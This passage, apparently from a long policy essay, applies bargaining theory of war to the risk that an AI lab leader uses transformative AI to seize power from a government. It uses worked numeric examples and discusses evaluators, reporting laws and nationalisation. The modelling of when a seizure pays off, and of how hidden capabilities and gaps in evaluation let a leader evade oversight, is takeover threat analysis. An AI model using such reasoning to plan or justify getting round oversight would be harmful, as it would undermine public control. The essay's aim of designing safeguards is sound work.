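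*Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay, 2013) uses a similar model and finds that a leader who reveals weakness by accepting a low offer does not invite a further demand. The proposer would let the deal stand because the offer was already the least that a weak opponent would take. Promising better terms after a refusal would cause more trouble, because weak opponents would then refuse the first offer in order to look strong.

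In this model, war can occur even when both sides agree about the odds of victory, because one side may not know how much the other would suffer from fighting. Fearon therefore rejects Blainey's view that war requires a disagreement about strength. Suppose everyone agrees that a seizure has a 60 percent chance of success and would destroy a fifth of the prize. A leader with no fear of prison would accept no less than 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the prize. A leader for whom prison would be as bad as losing half the prize would accept 0.48 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.28. If the government thinks the chance of a fearless leader is below one half, it does better by offering 0.28, which a fearless leader would reject. Testing the company's AI models would not help, because the government needs to know how much the leader fears prison.

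### What outsiders can't see

An AI company can use a new model internally for some time before releasing it, so outsiders who look only at its public products may misjudge its capabilities. Capabilities are also hard to measure, which is one reason Goldstein expects information failures in conflicts between humans and AI systems. Tests of how well a model writes software or plans an experiment cover only some of what determines p, which also depends on how soldiers, officials, staff and rival companies would react.

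AI companies do publish a lot about their models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in September 2026 that the company's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages. But he also conceded, as Ball (2026) emphasises in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A company with something to hide might publish much the same report, so a government may not be able to tell from the report whether the company is hiding anything.

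The leader's own knowledge has gaps too. The naval strategist Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, points out that a weapon kept completely secret tends to disappoint in use because nobody has practised with it under realistic conditions. A leader can't rehearse a seizure of power either. Governments also have secrets, such as how good their defences are and how far they would go to stop a seizure. A rational leader would therefore treat a high private estimate of p with suspicion, but an overconfident one might not.

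### An advantage that disappears once revealed

In February 1904 Japan attacked Russia after months of failed negotiations. Russian leaders had been almost certain they would win a war, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how far its own army had improved. Fearon reports that most historians think Japan would have accepted a compromise. Japan might have got one if it could have shown Russia the true odds. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its army, and explaining how it planned to win would have helped Russia prepare.

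*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) generalises this problem. A new tank still works after the enemy learns about it, but some capabilities may stop working because they depend on a weakness the enemy can then fix. In the 1960s the United States secretly became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. After a spy ring revealed this, the Soviet Union took countermeasures, and the United States took years to recover some of what it had lost. Such capabilities are hard to turn into political gains, because they don't deter anyone while they are secret, rivals don't believe a bare claim to have one, and demonstrating one may make it useless.

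Suppose a strong leader has a 0.8 chance of success only because of a hidden advantage, and that chance would fall to 0.3 once the other side knew about the advantage and responded. In the bargaining model, seizing control now is worth 0.64 to the leader. After disclosure, the bargaining range runs from 0.24 to 0.44, so even the best possible deal is worth 0.20 less to the leader than a surprise attempt. Both sides would prefer some deals to a fight, but the leader can't prove it is strong enough to deserve one without revealing the advantage, which would let the other side respond and weaken it.

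Disclosure can benefit the leader only if the most the other side would concede afterwards, p′(1 − d) + d, where p′ is the new chance of success, is more than p(1 − d). The chance of success must therefore fall by less than d/(1 − d), which is 25 percentage points in our example, or by less than 12.5 points if the two sides split the saving evenly. Meeting this condition would be difficult for a leader who relied on surprise, but not for one whose strength came from owning enormous data centres, which everyone can see.

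Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that states reveal some secret capabilities during long peacetime rivalries, when impressing an opponent may matter more than being ready for battle. They are more likely to do so when they could replace the capability and when the opponent would struggle to counter it. In 1983, for example, the United States released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about the shooting down of a Korean airliner. The United States had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

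A lab leader can't reveal their strength as safely as a state can. States maintain armies openly, and one can legally tell another that it would win a war. A lab leader who told a government "I could overthrow you" would invite dismissal and arrest, and the board, the police and the courts could all respond quickly. So a leader who does have that power has good reason to look like an ordinary executive. The government may then offer nothing, because it doesn't know there is anything to negotiate. It could promise generous terms in return for full disclosure, but would have little reason to keep the promise once the leader had lost the advantage.

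### How much a good test would help

Outside testing can give the government evidence that doesn't depend on the leader's word. Suppose evaluators can tell a strong leader from a weak one correctly 90 percent of the time, and the government initially considers the two equally likely. If they report that the leader is strong, there is a 90 percent chance that they are right, and the government offers 0.64. If they report that the leader is weak, the government offers 0.24. A strong leader now seizes control only when the evaluators mistake it for a weak one, which reduces the overall risk of a seizure from 50 percent to 5 percent.

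The same test achieves much less when strong leaders are rare. If the government begins with a 5 percent suspicion that the leader is strong, a report of strength raises it to only about 32 percent, because false alarms outnumber correct ones. This is still below two thirds, so the government makes the low offer whatever the evaluators find, and the risk of a seizure stays at 5 percent. To change the offer, the test would have to be right more than about 97 percent of the time. A real government would presumably investigate further after a 32 percent warning before making any offer, so imperfect tests may be most useful for showing where to look.

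### Reporting rules and outside evaluators

Most existing rules rely on companies to report on themselves. According to Anthropic's endorsement of the bill, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, release summaries of their risk assessments before deploying powerful new models, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York and Illinois have also passed transparency laws. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, partly to reduce what the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* calls the information asymmetry between frontier companies and others. The official guidelines and code of practice that explain this duty are not binding.

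These rules mostly address dangers other than a seizure of power. SB 53 defines catastrophic risks as those that could contribute to mass casualties or very large financial damage, and a seizure of power might involve neither until it was over. A report published when a model is released also comes late if the company has already been using the model itself. Still, legal penalties make false statements riskier, and incident reports may reveal abilities that a company hadn't advertised.

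Anthropic's proposals of June 2026 go further. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, companies would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. A rating and assignment system would stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator. The proposals also include civil penalties for false statements, protection for whistleblowers, and a power to block risky models. In the two-type example, penalties make it more expensive for a leader to misrepresent the company's strength, and independent evaluators make the government less dependent on the leader's own reports.

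*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines federal legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace of development at the frontier. Embedded evaluators are the most directly relevant to private information. With access similar to an employee's, they could see unreleased models and notice what a written report left out. Anthropic has already begun working with some embedded evaluators. Speed limits would help indirectly, since an evaluation stays accurate longer when the systems change more slowly.

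Accepting embedded evaluators may also signal that a leader isn't planning a seizure. A leader with nothing to hide loses some privacy and convenience by granting access, but one who is planning a seizure could lose everything. This is an inference from the bargaining model, not an argument Amodei makes. The signal works only if evaluators can choose what to examine and can report it to people outside the company, and if the leader can't dismiss them at will.

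Dario Amodei's proposals for monitoring AI lab leaders are awkward because he leads a lab himself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responds to Amodei's first essay on the subject by asking whether the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race he wants to slow. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that his proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Amodei's motives matter less if a legislature makes the rules binding and an independent body chooses the evaluators.

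So far the industry-wide commitments are voluntary. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary safety commitments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. A well-informed board could stop a company's leader early. But the government learns little from findings that stay inside the company, and a leader who controls the board also controls those findings.

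Mandatory government tests can also fall short. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal under which CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, would evaluate models before release but could not block them. Companies could also release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. The missing veto is a serious gap for keeping dangerous products off the market, but the deadline may matter more for bargaining, because an unfinished evaluation leaves the government unsure what the model can do. The institute concludes that CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

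Whistleblowers can reveal what formal reports leave out. A leader needs help to prepare to seize control, and each person who helps could warn the outside world. Legal protection makes such warnings more likely, and they can include facts about the leader's intentions that no test of a model would reveal. The protection becomes less useful as AI systems replace staff, because fewer people then know what is going on.

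### Could openness encourage a seizure?

A leader who had never considered a seizure, or had assumed it would fail, might reconsider if an evaluator's report showed that it could work. Suppose a leader holds 0.3 of the prize and believes a seizure has a 0.3 chance of success. A seizure then looks worth 0.24, so the leader is content. If a test shows that the chance is really 0.8, a seizure is worth 0.64, and the leader is dissatisfied.

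Whether this leads to a fight depends on who else sees the result. Suppose neither side knows whether the leader is strong or weak, and both think the two are equally likely. The leader's average chance of success is 0.55, and both sides would accept a deal that gives the leader any share between 0.44 and 0.64. If both then learn that the leader is strong, the range moves up to between 0.64 and 0.84. The public gets a worse deal, but the two sides can still agree. If only the leader learns it, the government makes its low offer of 0.24 and the leader seizes control. The danger is therefore greatest when only the leader finds out, which is roughly what happens when a company tests its own models and reports the results months later.

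That is a reason to give evaluators' findings to the government at least as early as to the company's leadership, but not a reason to publish everything. Publishing weaknesses in the state's own defences would raise the leader's chance of success without giving the government any new information. If both sides are cautious, the case for early agreements is also a reason to settle terms before the tests take place.

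Openness also helps the other side make a seizure harder, which reduces what it has to concede, as other safeguards do. But a leader who expects an inspection has a reason to attempt a seizure before it happens.

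## When do shifts in power make promises to share control worthless?

A lab leader and a government can fail to make a deal even when both know exactly how strong each side is. An agreement to share control of transformative AI would have to last for years, but the balance of power could change within months. Whichever side gains strength can then demand better terms, and the other side can foresee this.

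Fearon illustrates the problem with the years before 1914, when German leaders watched Russia's army grow. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for peace. But once stronger, it could have pushed harder there, and Austria would have had to put up with it. Fearon thinks such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. In this argument, a declining side fights because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept later, even if neither side has secrets and it doesn't expect to be invaded.

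### Powell's condition

Powell worked out when this problem makes a deal impossible. In his model, two sides divide benefits each year, and nobody can enforce their promises about later years. At any time, either side can use force to lock in an expected share of all later benefits, but doing so destroys some of them.

Suppose the leader's advantage is about to shrink. To prevent a seizure, the other side must offer the leader at least as much as a seizure would bring. The most it can offer this year is everything. In later years it will be stronger, and nobody would believe a promise to accept less than it could then win by fighting, so it can credibly promise the leader only the rest. If this year's offer and the credible promises together are worth less than a seizure, the leader does better to seize control now.

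The algebra uses a discount factor, β, which measures patience. If β is 0.9, a benefit next year is worth 90 percent as much as the same benefit today.

- The prize yields 1 each year, so the whole stream is worth B = 1 + β + β² + … = 1/(1 − β).
- By fighting now, the leader can lock in L and the other side can lock in S. By fighting next year, the other side can lock in S′.
- The most the other side can credibly offer is 1 + β(B − S′).
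- No deal is possible if L > 1 + β(B − S′).

Because 1 + βB equals B, the last line can be rearranged as

βS′ − S > B − (L + S).

The left side is the shift in power over the year. The right side is the surplus from peace, which is everything there is to share minus what the two parties could get by fighting. A deal fails when the shift is larger than the surplus.

Now let the other side's chance of winning rise by Δ and then stay at its new level. Each of L, S and S′ is a chance of winning multiplied by (1 − d)B. If we divide both sides by B and let β approach 1, so that both parties are very patient, the condition becomes

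Δ(1 − d) > d.

The shift must therefore exceed d/(1 − d) to prevent a deal. If a fight would destroy a tenth of the prize, a shift of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy a fifth, the shift must exceed 25 points, and if it would destroy half, no shift is large enough. The same limit applied to a leader considering whether to reveal a secret advantage, because revealing it also shifts power.

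### A leader whose advantage is fading

Suppose a leader's chance of success is 0.5 today and will fall to 0.2 next year, perhaps because rival companies are catching up. A fight would destroy a tenth of the prize, and the discount factor β is 0.9, so the whole stream of benefits is worth 10.

- Seizing control now is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 4.5 to the leader.
- Next year the other side could lock in 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 = 7.2, which leaves at most 2.8 for the leader.
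- That 2.8 is worth 0.9 × 2.8 = 2.52 today. Adding the whole prize for this year brings the value of waiting to 3.52 at most.

The leader therefore seizes control. Both sides would have preferred a permanent even split, worth 5 to each, to fighting, worth 4.5. But the other side would not settle for half next year, when it could get 7.2 by force.

The damage and the leader's patience vary across the table. The last column gives the value of waiting if the other side makes final offers from next year on and keeps everything that peace saves.

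| Fraction destroyed (d) | Discount factor (β) | Seizing now | Waiting, at most | Waiting, if the other side keeps the later savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 3.52 | 2.62 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 4.96 | 2.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.28 | 1.18 |

When a fight would destroy 30 percent of the prize, a deal can hold, because waiting is worth up to 4.96 to the leader and seizing control is worth only 3.5. The value of waiting depends on who has more bargaining power in later talks. Powell lets the declining side, here the leader, make the offers and keep the savings from peace. Fearon lets the rising side make the demands and leave its opponent with the least it would accept. Waiting is then worth only 2.26, so the leader seizes control. If the two sides split the later savings evenly, waiting is worth 3.61, barely more than seizing. The condition Δ(1 − d) > d therefore identifies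 cases in which even the most generous believable offer fails. Less generous offers can fail after much smaller shifts in power.

The impatient leader in the last row is the peaceful one because he or she cares mostly about this year, and the model lets the other side hand over the entire prize for a year. If the other side could hand over only half, waiting would be worth 0.78 and the impatient leader would seize control too. A real government could hardly give someone full command of transformative AI for a year and expect to get it back.

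A more patient leader would also act earlier. Suppose the leader can move at any moment and gets the whole prize until its chances begin to fall. With d at 0.1, a leader with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 would start to prefer seizure about two and a half years before that point. With a factor of 0.5, it would do so about five months before. A distant decline may give everyone time to find a solution, but the danger returns as the date approaches.

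### A leader whose power is growing

If the leader's chance of success will instead rise from 0.2 to 0.5, the government is the declining side. With d at 0.1 and β at 0.9, forcing a confrontation today is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 = 7.2 to the government. Next year the leader could secure 4.5, leaving 5.5 for everyone else, so waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 5.5 = 5.95, and the government does better to act now. It might remove the leader, cut off the company's chips or take over the company. Unlike a seizure by the leader, all of these could be legal.

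The leader would like to prevent this by promising to share control later. Even a sincere promise wouldn't help much, because next year the leader would be strong enough to insist on at least 0.45 of the prize, and the government would have no good way to refuse. A successor would also have the same power without having made the promise.

A growing company can reduce the danger by growing more slowly. Fearon points out that a rising state may gain from giving away some of the sources of its new strength, because this removes the reason to attack it. Under the European diplomatic practice of "compensation", a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. A lab leader could do something similar by delaying a training run or letting other organisations use some of its computing capacity. The speed limits that Amodei has proposed would also reduce Δ.

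A company can gain power relative to the government while losing its lead over rivals. The company's leader then has a reason to act before the rivals catch up, and the government has a reason to act before the leader does. This is probably the most dangerous combination, since neither side benefits from waiting.

Scholars disagree about how often such fears cause wars by themselves. The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious, and cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that preventive motives are rarely sufficient on their own. In Fearon's account, German leaders in July 1914 seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, so their fear of Russian growth made them more willing to risk a war but does not fully explain the war. A shift in AI capabilities might likewise cause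 harm mostly by making secrecy or a badly judged offer more dangerous.

### How fast could the balance move?

Evidence from November 2026 suggests that large shifts in power could come quickly. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, drew on unusually deep access to examine how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

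Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, drew a stronger conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which the company had told investors it "may imminently meet". She adds that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, now expects AI to fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought. But he considers a runaway acceleration after that point far from inevitable, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress.

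The difference affects Δ. If full automation leads to runaway progress, the first company to achieve it could gain a lot of power in a few months, and everyone else would have a reason to act beforehand. If computing power limits progress, the leading company might get faster without getting much further ahead, and whoever controls the chips would keep more of their leverage.

Even a steady pace of progress can turn a short lead into a large gap. METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. In METR's original chart, this length doubled every four months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the November update found some capabilities still improving exponentially. At that original rate, a company six months ahead of a rival could automate tasks about three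 times as long, an advantage it would lose if the rival caught up.

But these studies measure research and software, not the chance that a seizure would succeed. Newsroom America also reports that models still do worse on work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. A seizure would depend heavily on judgment, such as guessing which officers would obey an order and how the public would react. So p could change much more slowly than the measured capabilities, at least while models remain weak at judgment.

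Outsiders also have trouble estimating Δ. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable commercial motive, and METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But a government deciding whether it can safely wait needs to know how quickly the company is gaining strength, and much of the best evidence is confidential.

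### Would a government keep a promise not to take over?

The state, like rivals, can threaten a lab leader's position. In June 2026 President Trump said that the federal government might take direct stakes in leading AI companies. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reports that he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. In July, OpenAI was reported to have proposed giving the government 5 percent of the company, worth about $42.6 billion, to ease political pressure. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), an opinion piece, describes the arrangement as Trump demanding a cut in return for not attacking the companies.

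A 5 percent stake is much less than expropriation, in which a state takes property from its owner, and it might give the government a small interest in the company's success. But the government has become used to owning shares in private companies. Its holdings range from small mining firms to the chipmaker Intel, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, reported in December that the government might next take a stake in Nvidia, which designs many of the chips used for AI.

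Some commentators want the state to take full control of AI. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that a few oligarchs should not control it. Adam Thierer disagrees in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), noting that calls for political control accompany every major technological revolution. Amodei is uneasy about private companies building AI but prefers joint governance to control by the government alone, as Bolt (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*.

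Suppose a government promises a lab leader that it will never nationalise the company. The leader has good reasons to doubt the promise even if the officials are honest. Before the company builds its data centres and trains its models, the promise is useful to the government because it encourages the company to invest. Once the company has invested, the government no longer needs to encourage it and could take what it built. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which a worthwhile investment may not happen because someone else may later decide who gets the returns.

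Governments also change. Powell notes that political promises fail partly because one Congress cannot bind another. A president who made a deal with a lab leader might lose the next election to someone who had campaigned against it. The government's temptation to take over the lab would also grow as its systems became more valuable. Automation would increase that temptation further, because a nationalised lab that relied less on its researchers would lose less if they left.

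The risk of nationalisation needed to provoke a seizure depends on what the government offers the leader and on any compensation. Suppose the leader has an even chance of success and a fight would destroy a tenth of the prize. Seizing control is then worth 0.45 to the leader, and the government would concede up to 0.55 to avoid a fight. Suppose also that the government will soon make a single decision about nationalisation, which would leave the leader with nothing. A patient leader offered 0.55 would prefer seizure if the risk of nationalisation were above about 18 percent. If compensation would give the leader a fifth of the prize, the threshold rises to about 29 percent. But if the government offered only the leader's minimum of 0.45, any risk of uncompensated nationalisation would make seizure the better choice.

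These figures leave out the risk of prison, which would make a leader more cautious. They also take the leader's chance of success as given, although it is presumably tiny for most company heads today. Fear of expropriation gives them a reason to lobby, sue or move assets abroad, but it becomes a motive for seizure only when a leader has a real chance of winning.

Supporters of nationalisation hope to stop a few executives from gaining too much power, but a slow, public campaign may also give those executives reason to fear that their position will not last. A government therefore has reason to reduce their ability to resist before threatening to take the company, or to offer them terms they can believe. Public ownership may still be the better choice, since leaving a growing company alone could be worse.

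### The advantage of moving first

Even if nobody expected the balance of power to change by itself, one side could change it by moving first. Fearon imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because whoever is betrayed may not survive to retaliate.

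Suppose a leader who tries to seize control has a 60 percent chance of succeeding by moving first. The chance is 40 percent if the government moves first, perhaps by arresting executives and cutting off access to the company's computers. A fight would destroy a tenth of the prize.

- To give up the chance to strike, the leader needs at least 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.
- The government would have a 60 percent chance of winning if it moved first, so it also needs 0.54.
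- Together they need 1.08, which is more than the whole prize.

If a fight would destroy a fifth, each side needs only 0.48 and a deal is possible again. Powell shows that the same test applies, Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is now the gap between moving first and moving second, here 0.2. Choosing to negotiate shifts power towards the opponent by giving it the chance to strike first.

Both sides would still prefer some deals to a fight, since they can't both move first. But under any such deal, at least one side would gain by breaking it. An outside body that could stop either side from moving suddenly would restore a range of deals that both sides would keep.

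Fearon distinguishes this advantage from two others that people often confuse with it. If attacking merely takes fewer resources than defending, the bargaining range narrows, but the special problem of trust doesn't arise. If new weapons make total victory and total defeat more likely, cautious leaders may become less willing to fight. AI that helped attackers could have any of these effects, so we can't learn much from a claim that AI "favours offence" until we know which effect it refers to.

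He also doubts that the pure version of the argument has caused many wars. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, yet they had lived in peace with the same military technology for years. He thinks a first-strike advantage usually narrows the bargaining range, leaving less room for other mistakes. The same may be true of AI companies, which have coexisted with governments so far. But that record is weaker evidence than a long military peace, because each new model could change what a surprise move would achieve.

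### The price of staying on guard

Powell describes another way peace can fail, even if the balance of power doesn't change. Each side may have to spend heavily every year to deter the other from attacking, and winning a fight would end that expense.

Suppose the government spends the equivalent of 8 percent of the prize each year on watching and deterring a lab leader, and the company spends 4 percent on protecting itself from a takeover. If a fight would destroy only 10 percent of the prize and both sides are patient, at least one would rather fight than keep spending. Both would be better off if they could agree to stop spending, but each would then be exposed if the other cheated.

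In 1953, President Eisenhower thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but feared that the cost of doing so indefinitely would lead either to war or to "some form of dictatorial government". Permanent surveillance of AI companies might raise both concerns. Cheaper ways of checking what the companies are doing would make peace more attractive to both sides, even if the checks produced no additional information.

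### Concessions that strengthen the receiver

A government might try to satisfy a lab leader by offering a bigger share, but some concessions would also make a later seizure easier. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded a few tiny islands from Finland, apparently to help defend Leningrad. Fearon reports that the Finns refused largely because they thought Stalin would use the islands to press for more. The two countries went to war that winter, although both clearly wanted to avoid it.

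Fearon later showed that concessions that shift power can lead to endless further demands without leading to war. If each concession shifts power only slightly, the stronger side keeps asking for a little more and the weaker side keeps giving in, because no single demand is worth a fight. War requires a single concession that sharply changes the odds of winning, as giving up a mountain pass could.

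Powell found that how large a jump in power must be to cause war depends on who makes the offers. If the dissatisfied side makes the demands, it leaves its opponent none of the savings from peace, and even a small jump can lead to war. If the opponent makes the offers, it keeps those savings, so the jump must exceed d/(1 − d). A government that can set the terms of a deal with a lab leader can therefore take more risk in its concessions than one responding to an ultimatum.

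Computing capacity can be handed over in small amounts, so each transfer should usually shift power only slightly, though power may still jump once someone has enough to train a leading model alone. Handing over model weights, the files that store what an AI system has learned, is more like giving up the mountain pass, because whoever receives a copy can run the model without further permission, and nobody can be sure of getting every copy back. A lab leader who gave the weights to the government would lose much of the leverage that made the government want a deal. Command posts carry the opposite risk, because a lab leader's p could rise sharply overnight if the leader gained authority over a country's automated forces.

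*The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Paine 2024) models this problem. A ruler and an opposition divide an income of 1 in every period, and the opposition only sometimes has a chance to revolt. The ruler can make a temporary payment or share power permanently. Sharing power guarantees the opposition some income in every later period, but also raises the chance that a revolt would succeed. A revolt destroys a fraction μ of the income.

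If the ruler shares power, the opposition must then get as much as it could win with its new strength. If the ruler refuses, there is a revolt while the opposition is still weak. Paine finds that the ruler prefers the revolt when

Δp(1 − μ) > μ,

where Δp is the increase in the opposition's chance of success. This is Powell's condition again, with μ in place of d.

Paine's paper is about authoritarian regimes, but we can apply its model to a government as the ruler and a lab leader as the opposition. Suppose the lab leader has a 30 percent chance of seizing control and a fight would destroy a fifth of the prize. If the government refuses to share power and the lab leader attempts a seizure, the government's expected share of the original prize is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

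- If sharing power raises the leader's chance to 50 percent, the government keeps 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60, so it shares.
- If sharing raises the chance to 60 percent, the government keeps 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52, so it refuses and accepts the fight.

In the second case, both sides would gain if the leader could credibly promise to bargain as though the chance were only 40 percent. The leader would get 0.32 instead of the 0.24 expected from a fight, and the government would keep 0.68. But a leader who had the extra strength would have no reason to ignore it. The deal fails because the opposition can't make a credible promise, whereas most theories of power sharing focus on whether the ruler will keep one.

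The size of the guaranteed income doesn't affect the ruler's choice, because a larger guarantee lets the ruler pay less in the periods when the opposition is dangerous, and the two amounts cancel out. But the ruler can't recover the change in the odds. By this reasoning, a government should care less about how much money it gives a lab leader than about what the leader could do with the rest of the package.

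Temporary payments alone may be too small to prevent a seizure when the leader's opportunities are rare. Suppose the leader has a chance to seize control in one period out of ten, and β is 0.9. Even if the government handed over the entire prize each time, the payments would be worth an average of 0.19 per period, compared with 0.24 from a seizure. The leader knows that the payments will stop once the opportunity has passed, and so wants something permanent. Paine notes that some benefits, such as housing or public jobs, can win people over without strengthening them. For a lab leader, the nearest equivalent might be wealth that the government can't easily take back, though a very large fortune can also buy political influence.

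In Paine's model, the government can also be tempted to postpone an offer to share power. In the example where sharing power raises the chance to 50 percent, a leader who was sure of getting that offer at the next opportunity would take a temporary payment now and wait. In equilibrium, the government therefore sometimes doesn't make the offer, and the leader sometimes responds by fighting, even though both would prefer the deal.

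Giving the other side more strength can also help a deal last. In Paine's model, when the ruler can break the agreement later, the opposition may refuse even a generous offer unless it also gains the means to defend the deal. The opposition can also use those means to attack. In Chad in 1979, a peace agreement divided the presidency, vice presidency and defence ministry among the three main warring parties. Before the parties had merged their armies, the defence minister turned his troops on the government, and he had defeated it by 1982.

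## Can control of transformative AI be divided?

The offers discussed so far assume that a lab leader can receive part of the prize. If the prize is indivisible, one party must hold all of it.

Control of transformative AI might be indivisible for two reasons. First, a state normally has one final authority over its armed forces, because two rival commanders of similar strength could start a civil war. Second, if one AI system became far more powerful than all the others, its owners might sometimes give it contradictory orders. The owner whose order it followed would be in charge. The owners could require joint approval for every order, but then whoever preferred inaction would win each disagreement.

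### The parts of the prize

Most of what people mean by "control" is easier to share than this suggests.

| Part of the prize | Can several parties hold it at once? | Can one party sell it? | Can they take turns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | Yes, in any proportion | Yes | Yes, but they rarely need to |
| Chips, power and land | Yes, but training a leading model takes a large minimum amount | Yes | Yes, by sharing time on the same computers |
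| Offices | Usually one person each, but there are many offices | Not legally, in most democracies | Yes, as elected officials do |
| Vetoes | Yes, though too many would cause paralysis | Sometimes, by contract | Yes |
| Final command | Only by joint approval | Yes, but the buyer could take back the payment | Only if the holder steps down |

Final command here means the power to override everyone else. Whoever has it can confiscate wealth, abolish offices and ignore vetoes, so other people's shares of these are secure only if nobody has final command or its holder keeps promises.

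Suppose for now that both sides keep their promises. In the earlier example, a seizure had a 40 percent chance of success and would destroy a quarter of the prize, so any share for the leader between 0.30 and 0.55 was better for both sides than a fight. If final command makes up 80 percent of the prize, no simple division falls in that range, because the leader gets at most 0.20 without command and at least 0.80 with it. But if command makes up less than 70 percent, the government can keep it and give the leader enough of the rest to make a deal better than fighting.

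An indivisible prize also doesn't lead to a fight when one side would rather have nothing than fight for it. If a failed seizure, which has a probability of 0.6, would be as bad for the leader as losing half the prize, the leader's expected gain from an attempt falls from 0.30 to 0.30 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.

### Fearon's doubts

Fearon doubts that the issues in a dispute are often indivisible by nature, since one side can usually compensate the other with payments. Before the age of nationalism, princes often bought, sold and partitioned land. As late as 1898, President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

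Even when an issue has only two possible outcomes, the parties can take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. In theory the two candidates could have alternated, perhaps three years for one and one year for the other. Fearon doubts that anyone thought of this, because it would have broken too many conventions to work inside Spain.

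He concludes that domestic politics often makes a prize indivisible in practice. Nationalism, for example, made it harder for leaders to trade territory. A government might similarly have the means to offer a lab leader a generous settlement but expect voters to reject it.

### Awarding the whole prize by lottery

Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility cannot explain fighting even when nobody can divide the prize or pay for it. A fight is a kind of lottery, since each side wins the prize with some probability, but it also destroys part of the prize. The parties could instead hold an ordinary lottery with the same odds and avoid the damage.

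With p = 0.4 and d = 0.25:

- The lottery gives the leader a 40 percent chance of an undamaged prize, worth 0.40, compared with 0.30 from a fight.
- The lottery is worth 0.60 to the other side, compared with 0.45 from a fight.

Both sides gain from a lottery with the same odds as the fight, because together they keep the quarter of the prize that fighting would destroy. Both also gain from any other lottery that gives the leader between a 30 and a 55 percent chance of winning, so the original bargaining range still applies, with probabilities in place of shares.

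The parties can also combine a lottery with a payment. If command makes up 80 percent of the prize and the leader receives the other 20 percent, a 12.5 percent chance of command is enough to bring the leader's total to 0.30.

For cautious people, though, a lottery is a poor substitute for sharing. In Forethought's example of the United States and China, a lottery at even odds is worth only 100 units to a cautious country, while an even split is worth 5,000. A fight that destroyed a quarter of the winner's resources would be worth about 87 units, so the lottery is only slightly better than fighting.

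### When the loser refuses to hand over control

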